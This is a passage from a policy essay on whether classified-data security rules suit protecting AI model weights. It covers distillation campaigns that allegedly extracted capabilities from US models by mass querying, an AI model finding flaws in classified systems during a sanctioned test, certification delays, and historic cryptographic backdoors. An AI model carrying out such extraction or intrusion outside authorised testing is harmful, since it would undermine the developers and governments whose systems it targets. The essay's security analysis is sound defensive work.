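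This reverses part of the verdict in the table. For their two highest levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated facilities with shielding against stray signals, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Their central principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the work so that few people know all of it. They expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. A company can keep weights on a few well-guarded machines while research continues, but to protect ideas it has to restrict how researchers talk to each other. Even so, these measures are more or less how classified information is handled, and they suit training methods much better than weights.

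### Copying a model by questioning it

Someone can also get some of a model's abilities by using it normally, without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The second model has different weights but gains some of the same skills. Distillation is an ordinary research technique that companies use on their own models, but it causes disputes when a rival does it without permission.

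On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies say in a joint advisory that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also covers which models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

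No encryption rule could have prevented any of this. The weights never moved, and the answers went to account holders over properly encrypted connections. The volume of data wouldn't have looked like weight theft either. A billion tokens of English text is about 4 gigabytes, less than 0.5% of a 1 TB weight file, and sending text to customers is the company's normal business. The useful defences are commercial ones, such as checking who customers are and spotting accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions. In May, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the US government's plan to counter the practice would worry Chinese labs much. Four months later, the agencies were still describing the campaigns as under way.

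For the first premise, the advisory is good evidence that Chinese companies want American models' capabilities enough to work for years to get them. It is weaker evidence about the state. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies think the companies probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge, but that doesn't show that the government ordered the campaign. A working distillation campaign also makes a risky theft of weights less necessary. A model that anyone can query is a less obvious target for a government's best hackers than a war plan that the government can't get any other way.

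That changes when a company keeps its strongest model for internal use. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so a rival has to steal the weights or the know-how. Tighter checks on customers also make distillation harder and so give rivals more reason to steal, as Anthropic acknowledged in its own risk assessment. The first premise is therefore most convincing for unreleased models, and for attackers who couldn't train a comparable model even with the know-how.

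Supporters of classified-grade protection can fairly reply that no standard for securing weights is meant to stop distillation or careless talk. It would be odd to leave weights unprotected because ideas can leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting insights as an addition to protecting weights, and say that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and only level 2 on its insights.

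The reply needs qualifying, though, because at least one framework for weight security counts distillation as part of the problem. RAND's list of attack routes against weights includes model extraction, which Uren treats as another name for distillation attacks. How much the other routes matter depends on the purpose of the protection. If the purpose is to keep criminals or hostile states from running a dangerous model without its safeguards, the weight file is worth guarding even while other routes stay open, because it is the most direct way to get such a model. Guarding the file does much less to preserve an American lead over Chinese companies, because those companies have been learning from the models' answers and some of the lead consists of ideas. Aschenbrenner's argument that companies should accept a slowdown to avoid losing their whole lead to theft concerns this second purpose,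 which requires securing know-how at least as much as weights.

### What Mythos found in classified systems

The second premise is that protections for classified data withstand the states they were designed to stop. The most dramatic evidence against it in 2026 came from Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a hearing on June 11, he said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

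The statement is Senator Warner's account of what General Rudd had told him, and Rudd was not there to confirm it. Warner made it at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on another subject, titled *AI and the American Dream*. The four listed witnesses came from an industry association and three policy institutes. Warner has access to briefings that the public never sees, but he was also arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release, according to Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, and a striking example helped his case.

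Later that month, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest version, which appears in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together on highly sensitive government systems. The model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but could not necessarily exploit them that quickly. A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an attacker in, but reaching any secrets may take several vulnerabilities and a way past the monitoring. The NSA declined to comment.

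Shashank Joshi, who helped spread Warner's words by quoting them in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to read them literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and he regretted leaving out the caveats. The Next Web (2026) described the dispute as one over how to interpret a friendly test, which shows speed but is not a real-world breach. The AP's account leaves open whether the testers started outside the networks or with an ordinary user's login, which is the main question for a network with no connection to the internet.

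Warner's sentence is therefore poor evidence that an enemy could steal everything on the classified networks in an afternoon, but the official's version still counts against the second premise. These systems had presumably been through the government's own approval process, and a new tool found flaws in them within hours. A hostile state that had a similar model and could get it inside could look for the same flaws. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) adds that AI speeds up the search for bugs in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise, and recommends stronger isolation and detection in the meantime. A new AI data centre would have less old equipment, but its fast-changing machine-learning software would have many flaws of its own.

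### Intrusions into government networks in 2026

Real attackers also got into US government systems during the year. In November, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency discovered a breach of a system for analysing public and commercially available information. The hackers exposed unclassified data but did not put classified material at risk, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The hackers apparently used Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released to the public. In the same month, hackers apparently broke into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country share. Earlier in the year, hackers entered the Air Force's cloud computing system without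 affecting classified or mission-critical systems, a source told the AP, according to Phillips's *Hackers infiltrate Air Force systems, but it was more ‘nuisance’ than threat* (2026).

On December 4 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several of the recent intrusions, including into "sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI" (quoted in Political Wire, *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies*, 2026). "Sensitive" is a broader word than "classified", and if the CIA network is the one from November, it held unclassified material. The NSA's internal classified network failed for days that month, but officials said an attack wasn't the cause.

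None of these intrusions is a confirmed theft from a classified network. This gives the second premise some support, since the same agencies lost data from their ordinary systems while the officials say their classified systems were not breached. But the support is limited, because the reassurances come mostly from unnamed people and a real loss would probably stay secret. Artex is also a public tool that criminals have used against scores of businesses, so even a state's attack with it may be far below the operations at the top of RAND's scale.

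In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy defense secretary, disclosed that a foreign intelligence agency had got malicious software onto the military's classified networks in 2008. It started with an infected flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The software could reach networks separated from the internet because people carried data across the gap by hand.

The software on the flash drive ran on machines whose users could already read the data, so encrypting the disks and the cables between sites would have made no difference. The flaws that Mythos found would also help an attacker get around encryption, because they offer a way into a running system, which decrypts data for whoever controls it. Cleared insiders can leak data without breaking encryption too. In the cases where the method is public, the weak points were software, removable drives and people. None of these cases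 involved breaking encryption, which is encouraging for anyone who wants AI companies to adopt the approved algorithms. But the cases give no reason to expect that the algorithms would have stopped the attackers.

The handling rules can also create new things to steal. In September 2026 hackers took data on thousands of FBI employees, including new recruits and people in sensitive roles. *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster* (Sherman 2026) compares this to handing a foreign adversary a gold mine. *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta 2026) reports that the records show which analysts work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. A foreign service could use such a list to decide whom to bribe or blackmail. If AI researchers needed clearances, the government would hold files on their debts, relatives and foreign contacts.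 Those files could be stolen too, as were the 22 million clearance records that Aschenbrenner cites. Clearances may still be worth having, but the benefit depends on how well the government protects its unclassified personnel systems.

The year's intrusions also suggest that an AI company should compare its systems with the spy agencies' ordinary systems rather than their classified networks. A public AI service is connected to the internet, as the ordinary systems often are, but the classified networks are not. If the classified networks stayed safe because they were isolated, a company that copies their encryption but stays connected to its customers can't expect the same security record.

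## Whether certification keeps up with hardware and codebreaking

If a company accepted only certified encryption for its weights, it would have to wait for the government to certify each new piece of hardware before using it. It would also need the approved algorithms to withstand attempts by mathematicians, and lately by AI models, to find weaknesses in them. The company would control neither the speed of certification nor how long the algorithms stay secure. The argument's third premise, that companies can apply the rules for classified data without stopping their work, depends on both.

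### From the laboratory to the certificate

FIPS 140-3 validation, the government's test of the module that holds the keys and runs the algorithms, begins at a private laboratory. The vendor hands over the module and its documents, and the laboratory runs a set of tests derived from the standard. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the steps after that:

1. The laboratory sends NIST its full report with a signed letter recommending validation, and NIST collects a fee.
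2. NIST makes a short check, and the laboratory fixes any problems it turns up.
3. The report waits until reviewers are free.
4. The reviewers send comments. The laboratory answers them, sometimes after more testing, and this can go several rounds.
5. After a final check, NIST assigns a certificate number and publishes the result.

Some smaller approvals have to come before all this. Geomys is a firm that maintains the cryptographic module of the Go programming language. According to its *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026), the firm had finished testing version 1.26.0 of the module but couldn't submit it because NIST had not yet issued a separate certificate for the module's entropy source, which supplies randomness for making keys. The laboratory had earlier told Geomys that the queue for those certificates alone took up to three months.

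NIST's public list gives no average waiting time, but the research project sec-certs archives the list, so researchers can track individual modules. The total waiting times found this way exclude time in the laboratory.

| Module | Joined the list | Days before review began | Days on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go module, version 1.0.0 | May 2025 | 200 | about 340 |
| Amazon Nitro card security engine | May 2025 | 329 | 377 |
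| Intel FNIC control plane | June 2025 | 250 | 341 |
| Go module, version 1.26.0 | April 2026 | 87 | at least 205 |

The two Go rows come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for that module. The Intel module, which sec-certs tracked until May 2026, seems from its name to belong to a network card. The Amazon module, tracked until June, sits on a card in Amazon's own servers. The Intel and Amazon modules are the closest in the table to the hardware an AI cluster needs, and each spent about a year on the MIP list.

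The queue has since become much shorter. In October 2025, Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules on the list and only seven certificates issued in August and September. He estimated that about 15 people were doing the work and reported that the programme had promised there would be no queue by mid-2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for November 30, 2026 has 181 modules, 172 of them named. Of the named modules, 13 were waiting for a reviewer, nine of them for about a month or less. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had waited between 11 and 16 months, and the list gives no reason.

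The programme has nearly delivered what was promised, but review still takes months. Version 1.26.0 of the Go module reached a reviewer in mid-July and was still in the comment stage on November 13. It had left the public list by the end of that month, probably because NIST had certified it. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process, including preparation and consultants, takes 18 to 30 months and costs more than $200,000. That estimate assumes a queue of nearly two years, which no longer matches NIST's list. For a vendor that starts now and makes few mistakes, about a year from the start of testing to the certificate seems a better guess.

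### What a patch does to the certificate

A certificate covers one version of a module, tested in a particular environment. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) confirms that if the vendor fixes a bug, the old version keeps its certificate and the new one has none. Soon after a serious flaw is published and fixed, a customer may therefore have to choose between a certified version that attackers know how to break and a repaired version that no laboratory has tested.

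NIST strongly recommends installing the fix. It asks vendors to get the new version tested quickly and has an expedited route for repairs to published flaws. Other updates can take longer. Under the May 2025 edition of NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual*, an update that changed less than 30% of a module's security features joined the same first-come, first-served queue as brand-new modules. Under the same manual, when someone reports a flaw in a certified module, NIST and its Canadian partner agency may revoke the certificate, attach a warning to it, or leave it alone, so a module with a known flaw can still have a valid certificate.

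This is more a drafting problem than a security problem. A rule that allows only validated modules puts a company out of compliance when it patches one. A rule that also accepted a patched version while the vendor was having it retested would follow NIST's own advice and cost the company nothing.

### Yearly hardware

Certification accommodates new designs less easily than patches. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, said in 2024 that it would release a new generation every year, with matching network chips. Its network cards for AI clusters went from 400 to 800 gigabits per second in one generation, and it announced network speeds of 1.6 terabits per second per accelerator for 2026.

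If certifying a new network card takes about a year, the certificate arrives at about the same time as the card's successor, so a company that waited for certificates would always build with the previous generation. Accelerators and network cards are designed to work together, so delaying the card could delay the whole cluster. That could easily be a bigger slowdown than the 10% Aschenbrenner used to illustrate the possible effect of tight security.

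Software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) announced the certificate for version 1.0.0 of Go's cryptographic module. It also announced that version 1.26.0, which Go's developers had been shipping since February, had joined the queue for certification. The newer version adds ML-DSA, the signature method in CNSA 2.0, so anyone who insisted on a certified Go module in the summer of 2026 had to do without ML-DSA.

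Chip makers can avoid starting certification over every year. The certificate covers only the cryptographic module, which can be one small block of circuitry inside a larger chip. NIST's manual includes a type of submission, outside the main queue, for moving such a block to a new chip. A maker that kept its encryption block unchanged for several generations could presumably get each new chip certified much faster. This works only as long as the block is fast enough, which is a constraint when link speeds double.

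The November 30 list names storage drives, routers, firewalls and phone chips, but nothing from Nvidia or AMD, the two best-known makers of AI accelerators. Their accelerators may have older certificates or be among the nine modules that NIST doesn't name. Microsoft's cryptographic library for its data processing units, which handle network and storage traffic for servers, was under review, so the programme does review hardware of roughly this kind when a vendor submits it.

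### Eight hundred thousand boxes

The traditional way to protect a classified link is to put a separate encryption device at each end. One device encrypts the data and the other decrypts it, and the equipment on either side doesn't have to change. This works very well between two office buildings, but an AI cluster would need an unmanageable number of devices.

Take a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each with an 800 Gbit/s link to the network, and encryption devices that handle 100 Gbit/s each:

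100,000 accelerators × 800 Gbit/s ÷ 100 Gbit/s = 800,000 devices

At an assumed $10,000 each, the devices would cost $8 billion, twice as much as the accelerators if those cost $40,000 each. Using two layers of encryption, as in CSfC, would double the number of devices to 1.6 million, as would using a single layer at the 1.6 Tbit/s that Nvidia announced for 2026.

Faster encryption devices help, but not enough. Ciena's WaveLogic 5 Extreme, an optical modem for links between data centres, can carry up to 800 Gbit/s, and a version with encryption was waiting for a NIST reviewer on November 30. The cluster would still need 100,000 devices of that speed, one for every accelerator. Accelerators in the same rack also exchange data over connections much faster than 800 Gbit/s. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation these carry about 7.2 Tbit/s in each direction, so encrypting them would take 72 of the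 100 Gbit/s devices per accelerator. Each device also adds a small delay, and during training thousands of chips have to wait for the slowest one.

All this weakens the case for classified standards less than it might seem to, because those standards don't require an encryptor on every cable. Inside an accredited room, the walls, locks and guards protect the wiring, so classified data can travel over it unencrypted. Encryptors are needed where a cable leaves the protected space. A company that copied the whole classified system would therefore need very few encryptors, but it would need an accredited building. A company that kept its ordinary building and relied on encryption to make up for the missing physical protection would face the 800,000 figure.

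Separate certified devices therefore belong on the links between sites. A 1 TB weight file takes 80 seconds to cross a 100 Gbit/s link, so one pair of devices is enough to send a finished model between data centres, and two pairs provide two layers of encryption. Training one model across several sites needs far more capacity, but even a 10 Tbit/s connection would need only 100 devices at each end. The November 30 list has suitable products from Ciena, Cisco, Juniper and Nokia. The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) also places certified encryptors between sites, but leaves open whether even several in a row would withstand an attack by a state.

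Within a site, encryption has to come from the accelerators and network cards. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues describe, data reaches the accelerator encrypted, and the chip decrypts it internally, then encrypts it again before the host computer can access it. Someone who tapped a cable or took over the host would get only ciphertext. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short of this design. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate its memory, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will resist physical attacks.

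### Ways to shorten the wait

In June 2024 NIST began temporarily offering interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five and gave less assurance because reviewers checked less. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, from the testing laboratory atsec, called the queue "much improved" and said the offer would close to new submissions in December 2024. atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* counted more than 147 interim certificates. Lawlor, who works for a competing laboratory, thought they hadn't shortened waiting times significantly. The Go, Intel and Amazon modules support his view, since all three joined the list in 2025 and waited at least 200 days for a reviewer. Interim certificates also weaken the reason for wanting a certificate, because if a less careful review is good enough for a company's most valuable file, it's unclear why the more careful one is needed.

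Automation is more promising. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, a draft NIST published in April 2026, Celi, Calis and colleagues concede that reviews have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and with faster software releases. Their project has laboratories submit test evidence in a structured form that computers can check. That should reduce the rounds of comments that now seem to cause much of the delay. But atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* lists a talk that April on a roadmap for adopting the system, so it wasn't yet in routine use.

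Supporters of classified standards can also point to Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC), which exists largely because purpose-built government equipment took too long to arrive. Its paired commercial products work well for links between sites. But these products normally need FIPS validation themselves, so they still have to wait in the validation queue. The approved designs also don't cover the inside of a cluster.

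Inside the cluster, the best way to deal with slow certification is to start earlier. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to work with chip makers while a chip is still being designed, because security features take years to develop and a customer can't add them afterwards. A maker could then send its encryption block to a laboratory well before the chip went on sale. The largest AI companies buy enough chips to make such requests, and Google and Amazon design their own. A smaller company would have to choose from the chips on the market.

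Private AI companies aren't required to use certified modules, so a company could turn on approved algorithms in new hardware on the first day and leave certification for later. It would get encryption a year sooner, but in the meantime it would lack independent evidence that the maker implemented the algorithms properly. That evidence matters because, according to the NSA, products fail more often through bad implementation than through weak algorithms. The third premise holds up reasonably well for a rule that allows this approach and for certified devices between sites, but it fails for a rule that bans uncertified hardware from the cluster.

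### The warnings of December 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two main quantum-resistant algorithms approved in CNSA 2.0. Two days later, the NSA urged owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to move to those algorithms faster.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, lists the main instructions in the NSA's mostly practical guidance: inventory public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that issue digital certificates, decide what to do about equipment that can't be patched, and move web connections to the current version of TLS, the protocol that secures them. Operators should also find and remove several algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that some of these are widely used to secure websites,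 sign software and run cryptocurrencies. Where an upgrade isn't possible yet, the guidance allows larger versions of older algorithms as a stopgap, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

The discoveries that prompted the NSA's warning are still secret. The agency said that AI companies had disclosed them and that they affect some cryptography now in use, but it named neither the companies nor the algorithms, as Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings*. In a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices, the NSA said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. It used the phrase "significant threat" for the discoveries and the older worry about quantum computers together, so the two statements conflict less than the headlines suggested. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince,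 wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", according to TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026).

None of the algorithms the NSA told operators to remove had approval for national security systems. An AI company that had followed CNSA 2.0 strictly would have had nothing to remove when it read the guidance on December 2. This supports using the approved list as a minimum standard.

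This support is weaker than it looks, though, because the NSA wrote both documents. An agency that tells people to remove algorithms will naturally pick ones it never approved, whatever it has just learned. Better evidence is that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the advice to move to NIST's quantum-resistant standards a few hours after the NSA's announcement. Cloudflare had seen at least some of the secret findings, and others on the list may well have produced them. These companies have to run the new algorithms on their own systems, and they would have little reason to recommend them so publicly if they knew of a practical attack.

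### How slowly the government is moving

CNSA 2.0 dates from 2022, but its first hard rule for buyers has yet to take effect. Otto writes that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Some products may not be certified by then. SafeLogic sells a cryptographic module with a setting that allows only CNSA 2.0 algorithms. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected the module to be certified before the end of 2026, but on November 30 it was still in the comment stage.

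The rest of the federal government has longer. President Trump signed an executive order on the subject in June 2026, and news reports disagree about its final date. Otto writes that it moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin describe three dates:

- 2030 for agreeing on keys in the most important systems;
- 2031 for digital signatures in those systems;
- 2035 for everything else.

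The White House memo *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), from the same month, tells agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030. That wording allows for some systems to finish later, so it is more consistent with the three dates than with a single 2030 deadline.

The government's timetable is too slow a benchmark for an AI company. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029. Old equipment is the main reason the government moves slowly, since it may keep a radio or a satellite for decades with the encryption fixed in the hardware. AI companies have little old equipment because they replace their machines every few years, and a data centre that opens in 2027 can have quantum-resistant links from the start.

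### What the lattice result weakens

ML-KEM, the method for agreeing on keys, starts from a simple piece of algebra. A machine picks a secret list of small numbers, *s*, and publishes a table of numbers, *A*, together with the result

*t* = *As* + *e*

where *e* is a list of small random errors. Without *e*, anyone could work out *s* with school algebra. With the errors, finding *s* amounts to finding an unusually short line between points of a lattice, a regular grid in more than a thousand dimensions, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. ML-DSA relies on a closely related problem.

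Both algorithms save space and time by using structured lattices, in which the table *A* follows a repeating pattern. ML-KEM-1024, the version in CNSA 2.0, describes its table with 4,096 numbers instead of about a million. Cryptographers have long known that this is a risk, because an attacker might also be able to exploit the pattern.

Anthropic's result makes the gamble look slightly worse. TechSpot describes the method as an attack for quantum computers that beats known attacks only at key sizes much larger than anyone uses, and is considerably slower at today's sizes. Sabin reports that a group of independent cryptographers examined the method and said publicly that it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic still recommends both algorithms, but says it is "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The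 NSA's guidance two days later left both algorithms in place.

ML-KEM is CNSA 2.0's only quantum-resistant way to agree on a key over an open line, and ML-DSA is its only general-purpose signature. Both depend on structured lattices, so one new line of attack could weaken both. Until this year, it might have been reasonable to expect such an advance every decade or so. AI models now look for them around the clock, so that estimate is no longer reliable.

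A break in lattice-based cryptography would hardly affect stored weights, because they are encrypted with AES-256, which doesn't rely on lattices. Traffic that a spy records between sites is a smaller worry than it would be for classified documents, since most weights lose their value sooner. Forged signatures would be worse, because an attacker who could sign software in the company's name might get it to run on the machines that hold the decrypted weights. For firmware, the software built into devices, CNSA 2.0 already offers hash-based signatures, which a lattice break wouldn't affect.

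A company can also guard against a break in ML-KEM fairly cheaply. On a few fixed links, staff can carry a shared AES key to both ends by hand and skip ML-KEM. Elsewhere, the company can combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method so that an attacker has to break both. SafeLogic's module supports such combinations.

Much of the advice in December was about agility, the engineers' term for being able to replace an algorithm quickly when someone finds a flaw in it. Certification makes this harder, because replacing an algorithm changes the module, and the changed module has no certificate until NIST has reviewed it. A network card with AES fixed in its circuits and the key agreement in updatable firmware would be a sensible design, since AES is the part least likely to need replacing. But its owner would still need permission to run new firmware before NIST certified it. A rule that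 requires certificates without allowing for this would slow a company down when it urgently needed to replace a flawed algorithm.

### Trust in algorithms from the NSA

The NSA protects American secrets and also breaks other people's codes, and some cryptographers have, with good reason, never been comfortable taking its advice.

In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need for making keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. From a secret number *r*, the generator computes *rQ* and outputs most of one coordinate. It then computes *rP* to get its next secret state. Nobody outside the NSA knew how the agency had chosen the two points. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, showed why that mattered. If whoever chose the points knew a number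 *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they could multiply the output point by *d*:

*d*(*rQ*) = *r*(*dQ*) = *rP*

That gives them the generator's next state, which lets them predict every number it produces afterwards. The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the attacker first has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had planned it this way, and NIST dropped the method the following year. A module could pass government validation while using it. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall software. They had replaced *Q* with a point of their own, which turned the generator into a back door for someone other than the NSA. Even an American company that trusts the NSA completely should not want such a back door in the systems that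 protect its weights, because other states can take it over or find the key to it.

The algorithms in CNSA 2.0 have a much better history than Dual_EC_DRBG. Two Belgian cryptographers designed AES and won an open competition with it. International teams of academics and company researchers designed ML-KEM and ML-DSA for another public contest, in which outside experts spent years trying to break the entries. The NSA did design SHA-384 and SHA-512, but they contain no unexplained numbers, and researchers have been attacking them in public for more than twenty years. Dual_EC_DRBG was unusual because it was slow, came from the NSA and relied on two numbers that nobody could check. Outsiders found the problem within about a year.

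An older suspicion concerns the elliptic curves in a US signature standard from 2000, which depend on "seed" numbers that the NSA supplied without explanation. Critics feared that the agency had tried a great many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. CNSA 2.0 has dropped elliptic curves because of quantum computers, so the suspicion matters mainly to companies that keep them alongside ML-KEM as a second layer of protection. An attacker who knew of a weak curve would still have to break ML-KEM.

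## Whether passing an audit makes weights harder to steal

The fourth premise of the argument for classified-data standards is that a company that passes the regime's checks is protected. An auditor checks for conformity, meaning that the required controls are present. But security also depends on who is attacking. A system is secure against a criminal gang with $1 million if the gang would fail if it tried to steal the weights.

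An organisation can pass a security audit without being secure, and the reverse is also possible. In September 2013 auditors certified the US retailer Target as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard, and in November Target suffered a large data breach. The US tax agency requires passwords to expire after a set period, but people who keep having to learn new passwords tend to write them down near their computers. An office that let staff keep one good password would fail the agency's audit, but a dishonest cleaner would be less likely to find a password there.

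### What perfect compliance leaves open

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) describes both problems. Six researchers looked for what could still go wrong in an organisation that followed a security standard exactly. They examined three standards: the rules for anyone who holds federal tax data, the payment card standard (PCI DSS), and one of the standards for the electric grid. At least three of them read each document line by line, logged every rule that would leave an organisation exposed, and dropped any finding on which they couldn't all agree.

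The researchers found 148 weaknesses. The tax rules accounted for 81, spread across 309 controls, and the researchers rated 15 of the 81 as high or extremely high risk. They then asked four people who worked with the standards about 49 of the 148: two compliance officials from New York City's cyber command, a co-author of the grid rules and a member of the payment card standards council. The experts confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought another 10 plausible and rejected three. The researchers had favoured more serious weaknesses when choosing the 49, so the experts might have confirmed a smaller share of the full list.

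A gap in security rules doesn't necessarily lead to a break-in. New York had closed several of the gaps with measures that go beyond the tax rules, such as an automatic alert whenever a new device joined its network. But an auditor checking only for compliance with the rules would also have passed a city without the alert.

Some of the weaknesses would matter more for model weights than for tax records. The tax rules allow only people who need the data to see it, but they don't restrict machines in the same way. The researchers considered this a low risk, but it would be a serious gap in an AI company, where thousands of machines hold the weights and hardly anyone needs to read them. The payment card standard covers only the part of the network that holds card data, so a company could pass with no security on the rest. Under a similar standard, an AI company could pass with its engineers'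 ordinary computers unsecured.

All four experts had seen auditors use a standard as a line-by-line checklist, although NIST insists such programmes were never meant for that. Preparing for a visit by three auditors took New York's compliance team and several technicians about four months. At an AI company, some of that time would probably come from people who would otherwise look for real security holes.

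None of the three standards covers classified data, so the count of 148 is not direct evidence about rules such as IL6. But the tax rules take most of their technical controls from NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue that IL6 also builds on.

### Certified chips that made weak keys

A product can also be certified despite a flaw in what the certificate covers. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University's CRoCS cryptography centre in the Czech Republic and their colleagues discovered that security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been making weak keys for RSA, an older public-key method.

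An RSA key starts from two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. The owner publishes their product, *N* = *pq*, and relies on nobody being able to work out the primes from it. Finding large primes is slow work for a small chip, so Infineon's software built them with a shortcut:

*p* = *kM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, and the chip chose only *k* and *a* at random. In a 2,048-bit key, each prime is 1,024 bits long and *M* takes up about 971 of them, which leaves far less randomness than there should be. The other prime has the same form, with its own exponent *b*, so the published number gives the shortcut away:

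*N* mod *M* = 65537ᵃ⁺ᵇ mod *M*

Anyone can therefore recognise a weak key from its public half. To break it, the attacker guesses part of the hidden pattern and uses Don Coppersmith's method to recover a whole prime from partial knowledge of it. According to CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, this cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing for a 2,048-bit key and $76 for a 1,024-bit one, sums a criminal syndicate could easily afford.

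The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. Some were also rated EAL 5+ under Common Criteria, on a scale that goes up to seven. *ROCA* (2017), a commentary from the security company RSA, describes EAL 5+ as an extensive evaluation. Another Infineon chip, which PCs use to check their own hardware and software, had the same key generator and was rated EAL4, according to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*. In November 2017 Estonia blocked the affected national identity cards and began replacing their certificates (anarc.at, *ROCA*, 2017).

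The evaluators probably missed the flaw because the chips produced prime numbers and working keys, which is what a functional test would check. The researchers found the pattern by statistically analyzing a large number of keys, without taking a chip apart. This suggests that a laboratory could have found it too if someone had asked how an attacker might guess the primes.

One workaround CRoCS suggested was to generate the key outside the chip, using the OpenSSL software library, and then load it onto the chip. A rule requiring keys to be generated inside the certified chip would have forbidden this workaround.

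The flaw wouldn't have directly exposed an encrypted weight file, because AES-256 keys don't involve primes. But some of the affected chips help a computer prove that it is running trusted software, and an attacker who could forge that proof might get a server to send the weights to the wrong machine. A certificate is still reasonable evidence against ordinary mistakes, because laboratories catch faults before a product goes on sale, and those faults don't make the news. It is weaker evidence against mistakes that the test's designers hadn't thought of.

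### The signing key stolen from Microsoft

A better-known failure involved a whole cloud service, Microsoft's Exchange Online email, which the government had authorised under FedRAMP. In May and June 2023 a hacking group with ties to China read email on the service belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

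The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of federal officials and private experts, and it traced the intrusion to a series of avoidable errors:

1. When someone logs in, Microsoft's system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had somehow obtained a signing key from 2016 and made their own passes.
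2. Microsoft had meant to retire that key in March 2021. Staff changed such keys by hand, and after a change caused a large outage in 2021, the company stopped changing them at all. It had no alarm for keys that were too old.
3. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business and government accounts as well.
4. Microsoft's system accepted passes that it had never issued.

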